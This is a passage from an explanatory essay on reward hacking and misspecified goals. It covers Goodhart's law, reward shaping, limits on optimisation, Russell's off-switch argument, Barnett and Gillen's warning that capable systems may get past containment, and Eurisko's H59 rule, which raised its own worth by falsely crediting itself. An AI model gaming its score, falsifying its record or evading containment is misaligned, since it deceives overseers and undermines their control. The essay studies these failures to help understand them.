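The proof relies on a policy's value being a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy leads to it. If the robot whose goal omits the kitchen becomes 0.1 more likely to clean the attic and 0.2 less likely to clean the kitchen, its score rises by 0.1 while the real value falls by 0.1. Unless two non-trivial reward functions rank all policies the same way, a change like this always exists, and an open set of policies contains a small enough version of it.

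Ruling out bad policies does not help, because the set of policies that score within some small margin of the best still contains an open set. The same is true of the set of nearly deterministic policies.

By contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that when the set of policies is finite, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this result, which fails when the policies all lie on one line. For example, three policies might differ only in how often they clean the attic. Any reward function that distinguishes them must rank them from most to least cleaning or from least to most, so two such functions either agree completely or give opposite rankings.

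The same paper extends the theory to a robot that has the right reward but a wrong model of the world. Two models are exploitable if one policy beats another under the first model and loses to it under the second. If one of the models is the true one, a robot that plans with the other may choose the worse policy even though its reward is correct. Exploitability is nearly unavoidable on large sets of policies, and the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward on a finite set do not guarantee a safe model. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which a looser kind of safety holds.

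These proofs show that a harmful step exists, but a learner may never take it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and warn that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking. A robot that fully maximises a score that omits the kitchen will clean the attic and the bedroom, which is worth at least 2 to the owner. The reversals involve policies that fall short of maximising the score, and the robot abandons these as it improves.

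The definition is also symmetrical, so it covers policies that would be very good for people but score badly, even though a learner has little reason to try them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee. It proves that its repaired reward is unhackable on a set of only two policies, the best one under that reward and a reference policy. The guarantee doesn't cover policies reached on the way from one to the other, but it does address whether the finished system improves on the reference policy.

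### Adding hints without changing the best policy

When a reward arrives only at the end of a task, designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Under the exception for equivalent rewards, these additions are safe if the new reward ranks policies exactly as the old one did.

Rewarding progress towards a goal is not always safe. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the learner rode in a loop and collected the reward repeatedly.

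Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the rider starts 100 metres from the goal, earns a point for every metre it gains, and loses nothing when it moves away. A loop that takes it 10 metres closer and then back out earns 10 points. Ten laps earn as many points for progress as riding all the way to the goal, and the rider can keep circling to earn more.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of hint that cannot cause this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

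F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. The adaptive critic's error contains the same difference, with estimates in place of potentials.

Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1) and the rider goes from 100 metres away to 90, then to 94, then back to 100. The hints are +10, −4 and −6, which add up to zero. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the intuition behind the theorem is that the added rewards around any closed loop should cancel.

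With discounting, the argument needs one more step. Over three moves from state 0 to state 3, the discounted hints are

[γΦ₁ − Φ₀] + γ[γΦ₂ − Φ₁] + γ²[γΦ₃ − Φ₂] = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The middle terms cancel. As the ride gets longer, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero, leaving only −Φ₀, which depends on where the rider started and not on what it did afterwards. The hints therefore change the value of every policy by the same amount, so they don't change which policy is best.

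Ng and colleagues also proved that any hint without this form changes the best policy in some environment. The form is therefore necessary unless the designer knows more about the environment.

For several common learning methods, adding these hints has the same effect as setting the learner's initial estimates to the potentials, which gives it a head start. However, people often find it hard to put their advice in this form. The theorem also holds whether or not the original reward was right, so if the designers specified the wrong goal, the hints will help the learner reach that goal sooner.

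### Four ways for a measure to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

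Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests, because other things also matter. Suppose a score is the sum of skill and random noise, which are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. A candidate who scores 30 points above average can be expected to be only 15 points above average in skill. Choosing the highest scorer is still the best policy, but that candidate will usually be less skilled than the score suggests.

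In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate up to its design speed but read too low above it. Someone who learned in ordinary weather how readings relate to damage will underestimate the damage from a hurricane. The office robot is a similar case, because real value rose with cleaning time only up to 50 minutes.

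Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of a model that answers questions. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers need more words. A model trained to score well may then write longer answers that contain no more information.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. According to a well-known and possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

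*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions how useful this classification is, objecting that the adversarial category is too broad and that regressional Goodhart does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit. In the basketball case, choosing by height still gives a better team than choosing at random, whereas the cobra reward made things worse. A coach can also correct for noise by expecting less of the tallest players, but lower expectations would not have reduced the number of cobras.

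### Rare large errors and strong selection

Rare, very large errors largely determine whether strong selection helps or harms. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies scores that equal the real value plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones almost never occur, and the paper finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the real value, so that huge errors are more common than huge real values, Goodhart's law becomes strong, meaning that among the top-scoring candidates, a higher score goes with a lower real value.

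In a simplified example, a search produces 10,000 programs whose real quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The evaluator measures quality exactly, except that ten programs of ordinary quality trigger a fault that adds 100 points to their scores. Selecting the thousand top-scoring programs gives an average quality of about 9.5, because nearly all of them are good. Selecting only the top ten lowers the average to about 5, because those are the ten that triggered the fault.

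*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a favourable case, in which the real value has a thicker tail than the errors. Outstanding candidates are then more common than very large errors, so strong selection keeps finding them. In practice it is difficult to know which case applies, because designers would have to compare the score with the real value to measure the errors, and if they could compute the real value they would have used it as the score.

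### Training that misses even the stated goal

So far the argument has assumed that the system pursues the goal its designers wrote down. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the corresponding belief about machine learning the Objective Satisfaction Assumption: the belief that training produces a model that actually satisfies its stated objective. They argue that this is almost never true, and divide the shortfall into three parts:

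shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a model of limited size cannot represent the ideal solution. Estimation error arises because the model learns from a finite set of examples, which differ from the situations in which it is later used. Optimisation error arises because the training procedure stops before it finds the best model it could. The assumption holds only if all three errors are zero.

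Estimation error is the most troubling because it changes what the model learns to pursue, as with the robot that learned to scrub doorways. Maier and colleagues add that a system in use can change its surroundings, as when a recommender changes what its users like. They leave this out of their main argument because research on it is at an early stage.

They use this to argue for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI. The goal developers write down is a proxy for what they want, and training adds further error. Because nobody can write the real objective as a formula, nobody can tell in advance how thick the tail of the error is or where further optimisation starts to do harm. They regard the strong form of Goodhart's law as a plausible default and conclude that developers should stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin.

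The first half of this argument is solid but proves less than it seems to. A single wrong answer falsifies the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, so what matters in practice is the size of the shortfall. The second half is weaker because the results about tails hold for particular families of distributions, and not knowing how thick a tail is does not show that it is thick. The failures described in the two halves can also offset each other. A learner that never fully maximises a faulty score may stop before pursuing it becomes harmful, as the office robot would have done if its training had ended at 50 minutes.

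### How much optimisation is safe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved a theorem about that possibility in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They compare a robot that lacks skill with one that lacks the right goal. A humanoid robot with an untrained, random controller will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot that maximises a random reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set somewhere between these two outcomes.

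Their first theorem concerns how much information designers must supply to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold:

bits required ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the distance between the safety threshold and what the agent would achieve with a random reward. Designers need information to identify safe outcomes, and they have to identify many because most will turn out to be unattainable.

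Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a random reward leads to 0.01, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3 bits, and the requirement is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues reach a very different conclusion because they suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and that designers might need millions or billions of them. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on rough guesses about the real world that are not part of the theorem.

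The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so an agent that learned a flooded office was bad would learn nothing about an office with slightly deeper water. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes and letting the agent generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous. The theorem does not cover real learners, which generalise imperfectly between groups.

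Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is about limited optimisation. The agent weighs its score against staying close to the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the real objective, and a number λ sets how much the score counts. However few bits the designers supply, some score and some λ above zero produce a better result than those uninformed policies, provided only that the policies may turn out to differ in real value.

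This supports moderate optimisation, but the designer cannot use it to work out how much. In the office, stopping anywhere between 20 and 80 minutes of cleaning gives a better result than the start, but someone who has forgotten the plants has no way to know that 80 is the limit. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead keep learning people's preferences as it works. In a related proposal, inverse reward design, the robot treats the score as evidence of what its designers wanted.

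## Why such systems cannot adjust to what their designers did not foresee

Designers will not correct an omission from a score until they notice it. It would help if the machine could find the omission for them, or at least cope with conditions they did not expect. In 1960 Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel disagreed in *Science* about how far a machine can depart from what people have put into it.

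### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People found this belief comforting because it seemed to mean that they could always step in and change the machine's course. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, checkers programs could already beat the people who wrote them. Wiener acknowledged that these programs only reweighted factors a programmer had chosen, but the programmer no longer understood many of the steps that led to a move.

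Speed made this worse, because a person with a working off switch may still not know in time that he should use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, an illness in which the patient's muscles are sound but he cannot feel the position of his limbs, and so cannot stand. In his industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory run for maximum productivity may go bankrupt from unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

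Samuel replied that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from rare malfunctions, produces nothing that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by rules the programmer also specified.

Samuel was right that a machine's aims come from people, since even his learning program could not change the term that defined its task. But this does not make a machine safe, because a programmer can give it a goal that differs from what he wants. The bottle factory has no will, yet it makes unsalable bottles because its owner asked for as many bottles as possible. Wiener's warning did not depend on machines having wills. In 1952 he described their dangers as those of "a material embodiment of our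 own stupidities and shortcomings", a passage Samuel later quoted.

If, as Samuel argued, nothing comes out of the machine that the programmer has not put in, then the machine will not correct the programmer's mistake.

Wiener argues that the result will be bad if the machine's purpose is wrong and people either cannot tell in time or cannot stop it. This argument gives no estimate of how often both conditions hold. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". The later judgment is weak evidence against Wiener because Samuel remarks in the same comments that the automatic factory Wiener had envisioned still did not fully exist.

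### Noticing that something is wrong

Suppose the cleaning robot is pushing against the shut door again, with no designers there to help. To finish the job, it has to notice that something is wrong, represent what is wrong, find another action to try, and judge the result by the right standard. There is a different barrier to each step.

An adaptive system can detect trouble only through its score. At the door, an adaptive robot would get a clear signal because it would go from scoring 10 points a minute to scoring none. If it has a critic like the pole balancer's, the critic's estimate would be too high and the error would be negative. The dumping robot gets the opposite signal. It scores 20 points a minute by sucking up its own heap, so the error is positive and the robot becomes more likely to dump its dirt again. The 200 grams still on the floor do not affect the error.

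This can go on for months. Suppose, with invented figures, that Wiener's factory makes 10,000 bottles a day, sells 6,000, and measures its success by the number it makes. After 180 days the owner has 720,000 bottles he cannot sell, even though the factory has had a perfect score every day.

Even when the score does fall, the system needs time to distinguish a lasting change from ordinary bad luck. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, describes a simple learner that keeps a number w for how often something happens. Each time it happens, the learner replaces w with (w + 1)q, and each time it does not, with wq, where q is slightly less than 1. If the thing happens with probability p, w settles on average at

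w = pq / (1 − q)

Suppose the robot keeps such a number for how often going right takes it into the next room. With q = 0.9 and a door that has always been open, w is 9. If somebody shuts the door for good, w falls by a tenth at every attempt and has more than halved after seven. With q = 0.99, w starts at 99 and takes 69 attempts to halve. The robot adapts sooner with q = 0.9, but it also overreacts when someone blocks the doorway for a minute. Minsky points out that a noisy world requires long averaging and a changing world requires fast adaptation, so the designer has to compromise. The designer must choose q before knowing what will change.

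### Representing what is wrong

A fall in the score does not show what caused it. The robot can distinguish only four situations from its location and dirt signals. With four actions available in each, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible sets of rules. A learning procedure could try them all without finding one that treats a shut door differently from an open one, because "in A, clean" describes both. If the robot kept a record of its last move, "went right, still in A" would show that the way was blocked, but someone would have to give it that memory.

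Minsky analyses machines that recognise figures by a list of yes-or-no properties. With n properties, a machine can sort figures into 2ⁿ classes, and by combining classes it can define 2 to the power 2ⁿ patterns. In his example, the three properties are whether a figure consists of straight lines, whether it is all in one piece, and whether it contains a loop, which give eight classes and 256 patterns. Yet a square and a triangle have the same three properties, so no amount of practice will enable the machine to tell them apart. Minsky concludes that simple learning systems are useful only when situations recur and "cannot cope with any significant novelty". A system can apply past experience to a new situation only if it can classify that situation as similar to an old one.

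The list of properties can grow. Minsky reports a scheme by Oliver Selfridge in which the machine starts with a few operations on pictures, such as keeping only the edges, keeping only the corners, or filling in hollow shapes. A final operation turns the picture into a number, for example by counting the remaining points. Any sequence of these operations defines a new property. The machine applies random sequences to pictures of the letters A and O while a person tells it which letter each picture shows. It discards the sequences that don't help tell the letters apart and builds new ones that resemble the successful ones.

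Modern neural networks also learn their own features, far better than any machine of Selfridge's time, but they still depend on what their sensors supply and which answers somebody scores. A machine that combines operations on pictures will not produce a feature that depends on smell. It also will not keep a feature that has no effect on its score, even if people would care about it.

### The qualification problem and MYCIN

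A designer cannot foresee every condition that a rule needs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, met this difficulty when he tried to write down common-sense knowledge in formal logic. For example, a rule for crossing a river in a rowing boat must specify that the oars and rowlocks are present, are unbroken and fit each other. Each added condition makes the rule harder to use, and people can still think of others that the author left out. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. It also affects the delivery program described earlier, whose rule for driving the van required a parcel and fuel but did not mention keys, tyres or road closures.

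People cope by assuming that nothing is in the way unless they have reason to think otherwise. McCarthy's *Circumscription* formalizes this assumption. The program conjectures that the facts it has are all the relevant ones, and plans on that basis. It can carry out the plan at once or first look for more facts that might change it. If it then receives the fact that the boat has a leak, it withdraws the conjecture. The designer can therefore write a short rule, but the program still needs a term for "a thing that stops a boat from working", and the leak has to reach it as a fact in its own language.

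McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, examined MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Doctors answered its questions about the patient, the symptoms and the laboratory tests, and the program matched the answers against its rules and recommended a course of antibiotics. When people used it as its designers intended, it scored better than medical students and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists.

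According to McCarthy, MYCIN could have information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It asked many questions about the current patient but never compared the infections of two patients, so McCarthy thought it would be difficult to make MYCIN learn from experience.

When a doctor entered a bacterium that MYCIN's designers had not known about, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response", which at least showed the doctor that something was wrong. Its answer for cholera was more dangerous. If the doctor entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy writes that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. A physician would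 know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too.

McCarthy uses the case to show that MYCIN had no information about its own limitations. The case also shows that a closed representation restricts a program's goal as well as its means of reaching it. A program with no term for death cannot rank one treatment above another because the patient would survive it. The designers could have kept improving MYCIN's rules for choosing antibiotics, and the program still would not have compared treatments by whether the patient survived.

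McCarthy grants that MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood its limitations. Some of the experts he asked thought doctors could safely buy it for their own computers if someone kept its database up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable outside experiments. Language models trained on huge amounts of text have since acquired much of the everyday knowledge that MYCIN lacked, so lack of such knowledge is less of an obstacle than it was in 1984. But the knowledge helps only if it affects which action the system chooses, and it would not do so in the robot that shoots at anything blue.

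### Finding something else to try

A system may detect an obstacle correctly and still not find a way round it. A common search method is hill-climbing, in which the system makes small changes, keeps those that raise the score, and repeats. Minsky values it because the effort of finding the best direction grows only in proportion to the number of things the system can vary. Hill-climbing can get stuck on a low peak, but he thinks the more basic trouble in difficult problems is finding any significant peak at all. In such problems, most small changes leave the score the same and a few change it a great deal. Minsky calls the flat regions "mesas", and a system that takes small steps on one wanders without learning anything.

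A combination lock with three dials of ten digits is a simple example. If the lock gives no sign until all three digits are right, a thief usually learns nothing from turning one dial and may have to try all 1,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at its own correct digit, he needs at most 30 settings.

Now suppose the cleaning robot has an arm. To get through the door, it must take hold of the handle, press it down, and push while still pressing. Doing only one or two of these earns no points, so hill-climbing does not favour them over any other movement. The robot already has all the actions it needs, but learning to combine them may take so long that in practice it never opens the door. As Minsky remarks, any problem with a test for correct answers is in one sense trivial, because a blind search through every possibility will eventually solve it.

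The usual remedy is to change which attempts count as neighbours. If the designer gives the robot "open the door" as a single action, success is one step away. Minsky calls the structure that makes one attempt close to another a "heuristic connection", and suggests that hill-climbing might work again with a different one. Designers can also reward partial progress, but only if they know which steps are progress, and they do not know this for an obstacle they did not foresee.

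### Judging the result by the right standard

Even if the robot gets past the door, it still evaluates its actions there by its score, which it is not allowed to change. Designers usually impose this restriction deliberately, as Samuel did when he held piece advantage fixed.

Letting the robot rewrite its score would not help by itself, because the robot would need some way to decide whether a new score is better than the old one. If it uses the old score, which counts grams sucked up, it will prefer whatever change leads it to suck up more. If it uses the points it would receive under the new score, it can choose a score that gives it a million points for standing still. If the same designers supply a third standard, they may have left the plants out of that too.

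However long a system trains, it cannot learn the right standard of success if the training does not include it. Wiener's example is a learning machine that decides when to press the button in a nuclear war. It cannot learn from real wars, because enough of them to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning these games differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country, and more practice would only make it better at winning by those rules.

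### How far "cannot" is true

The claim that these systems cannot adjust is true of some kinds of adjustment and false of others.

| What adjustment requires | Fixed heuristic system | Adaptive heuristic system | System whose rules an outside agent rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something is wrong | Only where the designers wrote a check | Yes, if the score falls; no, if the score omits the harm | Yes, if the agent looks at more than the score |
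| Representing what is wrong | Only with its built-in features | Only with its features and the combinations it can form from them | Yes, if the agent can add a feature and the sensors supply the data |
| Finding another action | Only from its existing rules | Yes, within its repertoire, if the search has a direction or enough time | Yes, within what the hardware can do |
| Judging by the right standard | No, because it makes no judgement | Only if the score is already right | Only if the agent knows the real objective and may change the score |

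An adaptive system can therefore change how it pursues its goal, within the limits of its representation, and tests with unexpected obstacles can measure how much this helps. It cannot replace a wrong goal with the right one. The claim that such systems cannot adjust is too strong for the shut door, where learning, memory or a longer search might be enough, but it fits the dumping robot much better.

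An outside agent can considerably lower the barriers in the first three rows. When the Breakout ball got stuck in a loop, Codex wrote a rule that the player program could not have written. But an agent with only the score to guide it does not lower the barrier in the last row, because the program and agent then form one larger adaptive system with a richer representation and the same goal. Wiener arranged machines by level in a similar way, with a rigid policy at the lowest level and a policy that improves with learning at the next. He saw no definite limit to how many levels people could build. Each new level can adjust something that was fixed at the level below, but it needs a standard for doing so.

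### Whether trained systems pursue the score

So far "pursue" has described everything from a planner with a written goal to a robot with a few reflexes, but some trained systems may not pursue their score at all. During training, the score strengthens some tendencies and weakens others. Designers often stop computing it afterwards. The actor that learned to balance a pole tends to push right when the pole leans right, but it has no description of an upright pole and no aim of earning reward. On this view, a trained system carries out habits that scored well during training, and anyone who says it wants a high score is confusing the training process with the system it produced.

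The opposing view starts from systems that look ahead, such as Samuel's program. Training might produce lookahead even if nobody designed it. If tasks vary enough, fixed habits will often fail, while a system that works out which action leads to a result will keep scoring. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that any AI able to do very hard tasks will choose its actions in roughly this way. They add that the result it aims at may not be the one its designers wanted, because many different goals would have produced the same behaviour in training.

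Good performance in training is compatible with both views. To tell them apart, researchers have to create a situation in which following the habit and pursuing a high score require different actions, as they did with the video game CoinRun.

A trained system may consist of habits or work towards a result, and this affects how it fails. If it consists of habits, it becomes a fixed heuristic system once training stops, however it acquired its rules. A robot that learned to scrub doorways, for example, will go on scrubbing clean ones even though this earns it no points. A system that works towards a result can find new means when the old ones fail, but it will use them for whatever result it learned to aim at. Real systems probably mix the two in different proportions, so we can infer little about one system from evidence about another.

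### Whether hard tasks force systems to become robust

Minsky began his survey by imagining a visitor from another planet who hears both that computers must be restrained before they overwhelm humanity and that they are dull and show "slavish obedience." People still make both complaints when they claim that adaptive systems are dangerous and that they cannot handle surprises. In their Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Barnett and Gillen argue that any system capable enough to do large-scale science must be able to handle surprises.

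Barnett and Gillen contrast curing cancer with baking a cake, which someone can do by following exact instructions without knowing what they are for. Nobody can write out the steps for curing cancer, so people can specify only the outcome and must leave the system to find the steps. The obstacles along the way are unpredictable and often unlike earlier ones, so a system that succeeds must be able to get past obstacles that nobody foresaw. They think it will do this by choosing actions because they lead to the outcome.

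If they are right, the shut door is a problem only for weak systems. A stronger system would still have the wrong goal and would do more harm, because its skill at getting past obstacles may also let it get past the people trying to contain it. They conclude that catastrophe is the default result of building powerful AI by current methods.

Barnett and Gillen's argument describes what a system must be like to do such tasks, but it does not show that a given training method will produce one. A system may also be robust in some settings and not in others, coping with most surprises in a computer program but hardly any in a kitchen. And people could deal with the unexpected parts themselves. Barnett and Gillen reply to this last point that they do not expect AI-assisted research to be both safe and much faster than research is now. They accept that AI can be safe and useful for easier work,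 such as writing relatively simple code, and that the systems of 2024 did not seem dangerously capable. They also think that some sections of their report probably contain mistakes, and that these could plausibly change its conclusions dramatically.

### A machine that is uncertain of its objective

In what Stuart Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes instead that the machine pursue whatever people prefer, start out uncertain what that is, and learn about it from their behaviour. He points out that in the 1980s AI researchers accepted that machines must be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions. Yet most went on treating the objective as known, even in problems such as recommending medical treatment, where the wishes of patients,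 relatives and hospitals vary from case to case.

Russell and his colleagues express this idea as an "assistance game". A person and a robot act together, and the robot is designed to maximise the person's payoff, which only she knows. The robot gives each possible payoff a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes her. According to one result, a robot that is uncertain about her preferences never has a reason to prevent her from switching it off, as long as she decides well.

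Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the office robot could move the plants and clean under them. It gives a 70% chance that the owner would value this at +10 and a 30% chance that she would value it at −20. Its options are worth:

- Moving the plants at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- Switching itself off: 0
- Letting the owner decide, if she stops it whenever the value is negative: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

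The robot does best to let her decide. If it were certain of the +10, deferring would be worth no more than going ahead. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only 0.5, so the robot would do better to move the plants without asking. Researchers have extended the model to people who make mistakes, but the example shows that whether the robot defers depends on how reliable it estimates those people to be.

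Russell also reports that such a robot will generally avoid changing things whose value it does not know. That would protect the plants before anyone had said they cared about them. He lists several open problems, including how to weigh different people's interests and how to keep a machine from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

One objection, which Russell concedes, is that uncertainty alone does not change what the robot does. If it can learn nothing more about the owner's wishes, it should act on the average value, here +1, and move the plants, just as it would if someone had programmed +1 as its goal. Russell replies that the robot should not rely on the average if more evidence may arrive, and that his model differs from the standard one mainly in this flow of information from people while the machine is running. But the information has to arrive before the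 machine acts, so the proposal does not remove Wiener's problem of speed.

The robot can also learn only those preferences that its designers treated as possible. It updates the probability of each preference by multiplying it by how well that preference explains what the owner does, so a preference that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever she does. Russell notes that the proof that such a robot does people no harm on average depends on assumptions about which preferences it considers possible at the start. If the designers left out the possibility that the owner cares about her plants, the robot could watch her water them every morning and attribute this to some other preference that they did include.

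## Case reports of programs that satisfied the wrong goal

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976 as a program that would find new rules of thumb by itself. In the early 1980s it won a national war-game tournament two years running. It also produced a rule that reached almost the highest possible rating without discovering anything. In both cases the program had found an unexpected way to score highly, but Lenat wanted only the tournament wins.

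### How Eurisko made and rated its rules

Eurisko stored everything it worked on as a "unit", a record with named slots. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) prints the unit for an energy gun, a weapon in the war game Traveller. Its slots include the categories the gun belongs to, the damage it does, the unit's creator, and two ratings from 0 to 1,000. The first rates how useful energy guns are on a ship. It started at 500 and fell to 100 because simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be invulnerable to them. The second rates how useful the unit has been to the program's own research. It fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time comparing the gun with other weapons, with little result.

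The heuristics were also units, each with its own worth, so one rule could examine, alter or delete another just as it could a weapon. The program kept lists of tasks, each with a priority and the reasons for doing it. It took the most promising task, collected the rules that might help, ran them and recorded what happened. It could use worth, among other things, to decide which rules to prefer, so a highly rated rule had more influence.

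For years this produced almost nothing of value. Each rule consisted of two large blocks of code, one for when to apply it and one for what to do, and an automatic change to either block usually made the rule useless or worse. Lenat gradually divided the blocks among dozens of small slots, reducing the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Automatic changes to these shorter pieces were much more likely to produce sensible rules.

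Eurisko could then learn from some of its own mistakes. One rule, H12, had worked well many times, so Eurisko followed another rule and made H12 more general by changing an "and" to an "or" in its quick test of whether it might be relevant. The altered rule passed the quick test far more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic. Because most of these new rules were probably too sweeping, the program followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. Two of them, one in a modified form, became permanent.

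### The rule that took credit

H59, one of the first rules that Eurisko created, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement but could not see what was so good about it. He monitored it and eventually found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

In an invented example, a rule starts with a worth of 500 and gains 10 points for every valuable conjecture that carries its name. A rule that makes two such conjectures a day needs 25 days to reach the top of the scale. If the other rules together make 50 a day, a rule that adds its name to all of them reaches the top in one day.

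Lenat wanted a rule's worth to reflect what it had contributed. The program inferred this from the recorded names, which was reasonable as long as a name appeared there only after a real discovery, but nothing in the program enforced that condition. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, wrote that the heuristic H59, in effect, "had learned how to cheat". H59 needed no concept of credit or honesty to do this. The program produced new rules and favoured those with a high worth, and H59 happened to raise its own worth by writing in a slot.

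Lenat found this kind of failure difficult to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This partly departed from his design, which did not distinguish ordinary rules from rules about rules. He had even stored the main control loop as units so that the program could improve it, but its changes to the loop had always caused bugs.

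Samuel had likewise kept one term of his checkers formula out of the program's reach. Protecting the evaluator this way stops a rule from falsifying its own record but does not make the record a good measure. Without any tampering, a rule could still have gained worth by producing conjectures that the program rated highly but no mathematician would care about.

In a second failure, during what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be eliminated. This rule was itself machine-made, and it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted. Lenat attributes this to luck. If the program had gone through its rules in another order, it might have deleted much of what it had learned before it reached this one.

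### Fleets built out of loopholes

In the Traveller tournament, each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of futuristic warships. More than a hundred pages of rules set out the costs and constraints. A ship had about 50 adjustable features and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, which made far too many combinations to try them all. Lenat entered the rules into Eurisko by hand, as 146 units, and gave it a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The program altered the fleet, simulated a battle against the old version, and tried to extract a design rule from the result.

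Most of the human players in 1981 brought about twenty ships with big guns and light armour. The game's designers had also concluded from a computer analysis that about twenty giant ships were best. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left the enemy with 15 ships and Eurisko with 81. Three exchanges later, the enemy had one and Eurisko had 46. Several opponents resigned early, one before firing a shot.

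Many of the fleet's strengths came from oddities in the rules. For instance, when a shot hit a ship's crew, the rules reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first such hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Most of its ships also carried a single laser, which was useless as a weapon but absorbed some of the damage.

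Eurisko's strangest ship design came about by accident. In one simulated battle, a lifeboat was the only survivor on its side, and the enemy could not hit it in round after round. Eurisko then included a tiny, very agile ship of this kind in its fleet. In the final, Lenat told his opponent that if he began to lose, he would leave only that ship in the front line, withdraw and repair the others, and in effect start the battle again, as often as necessary. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

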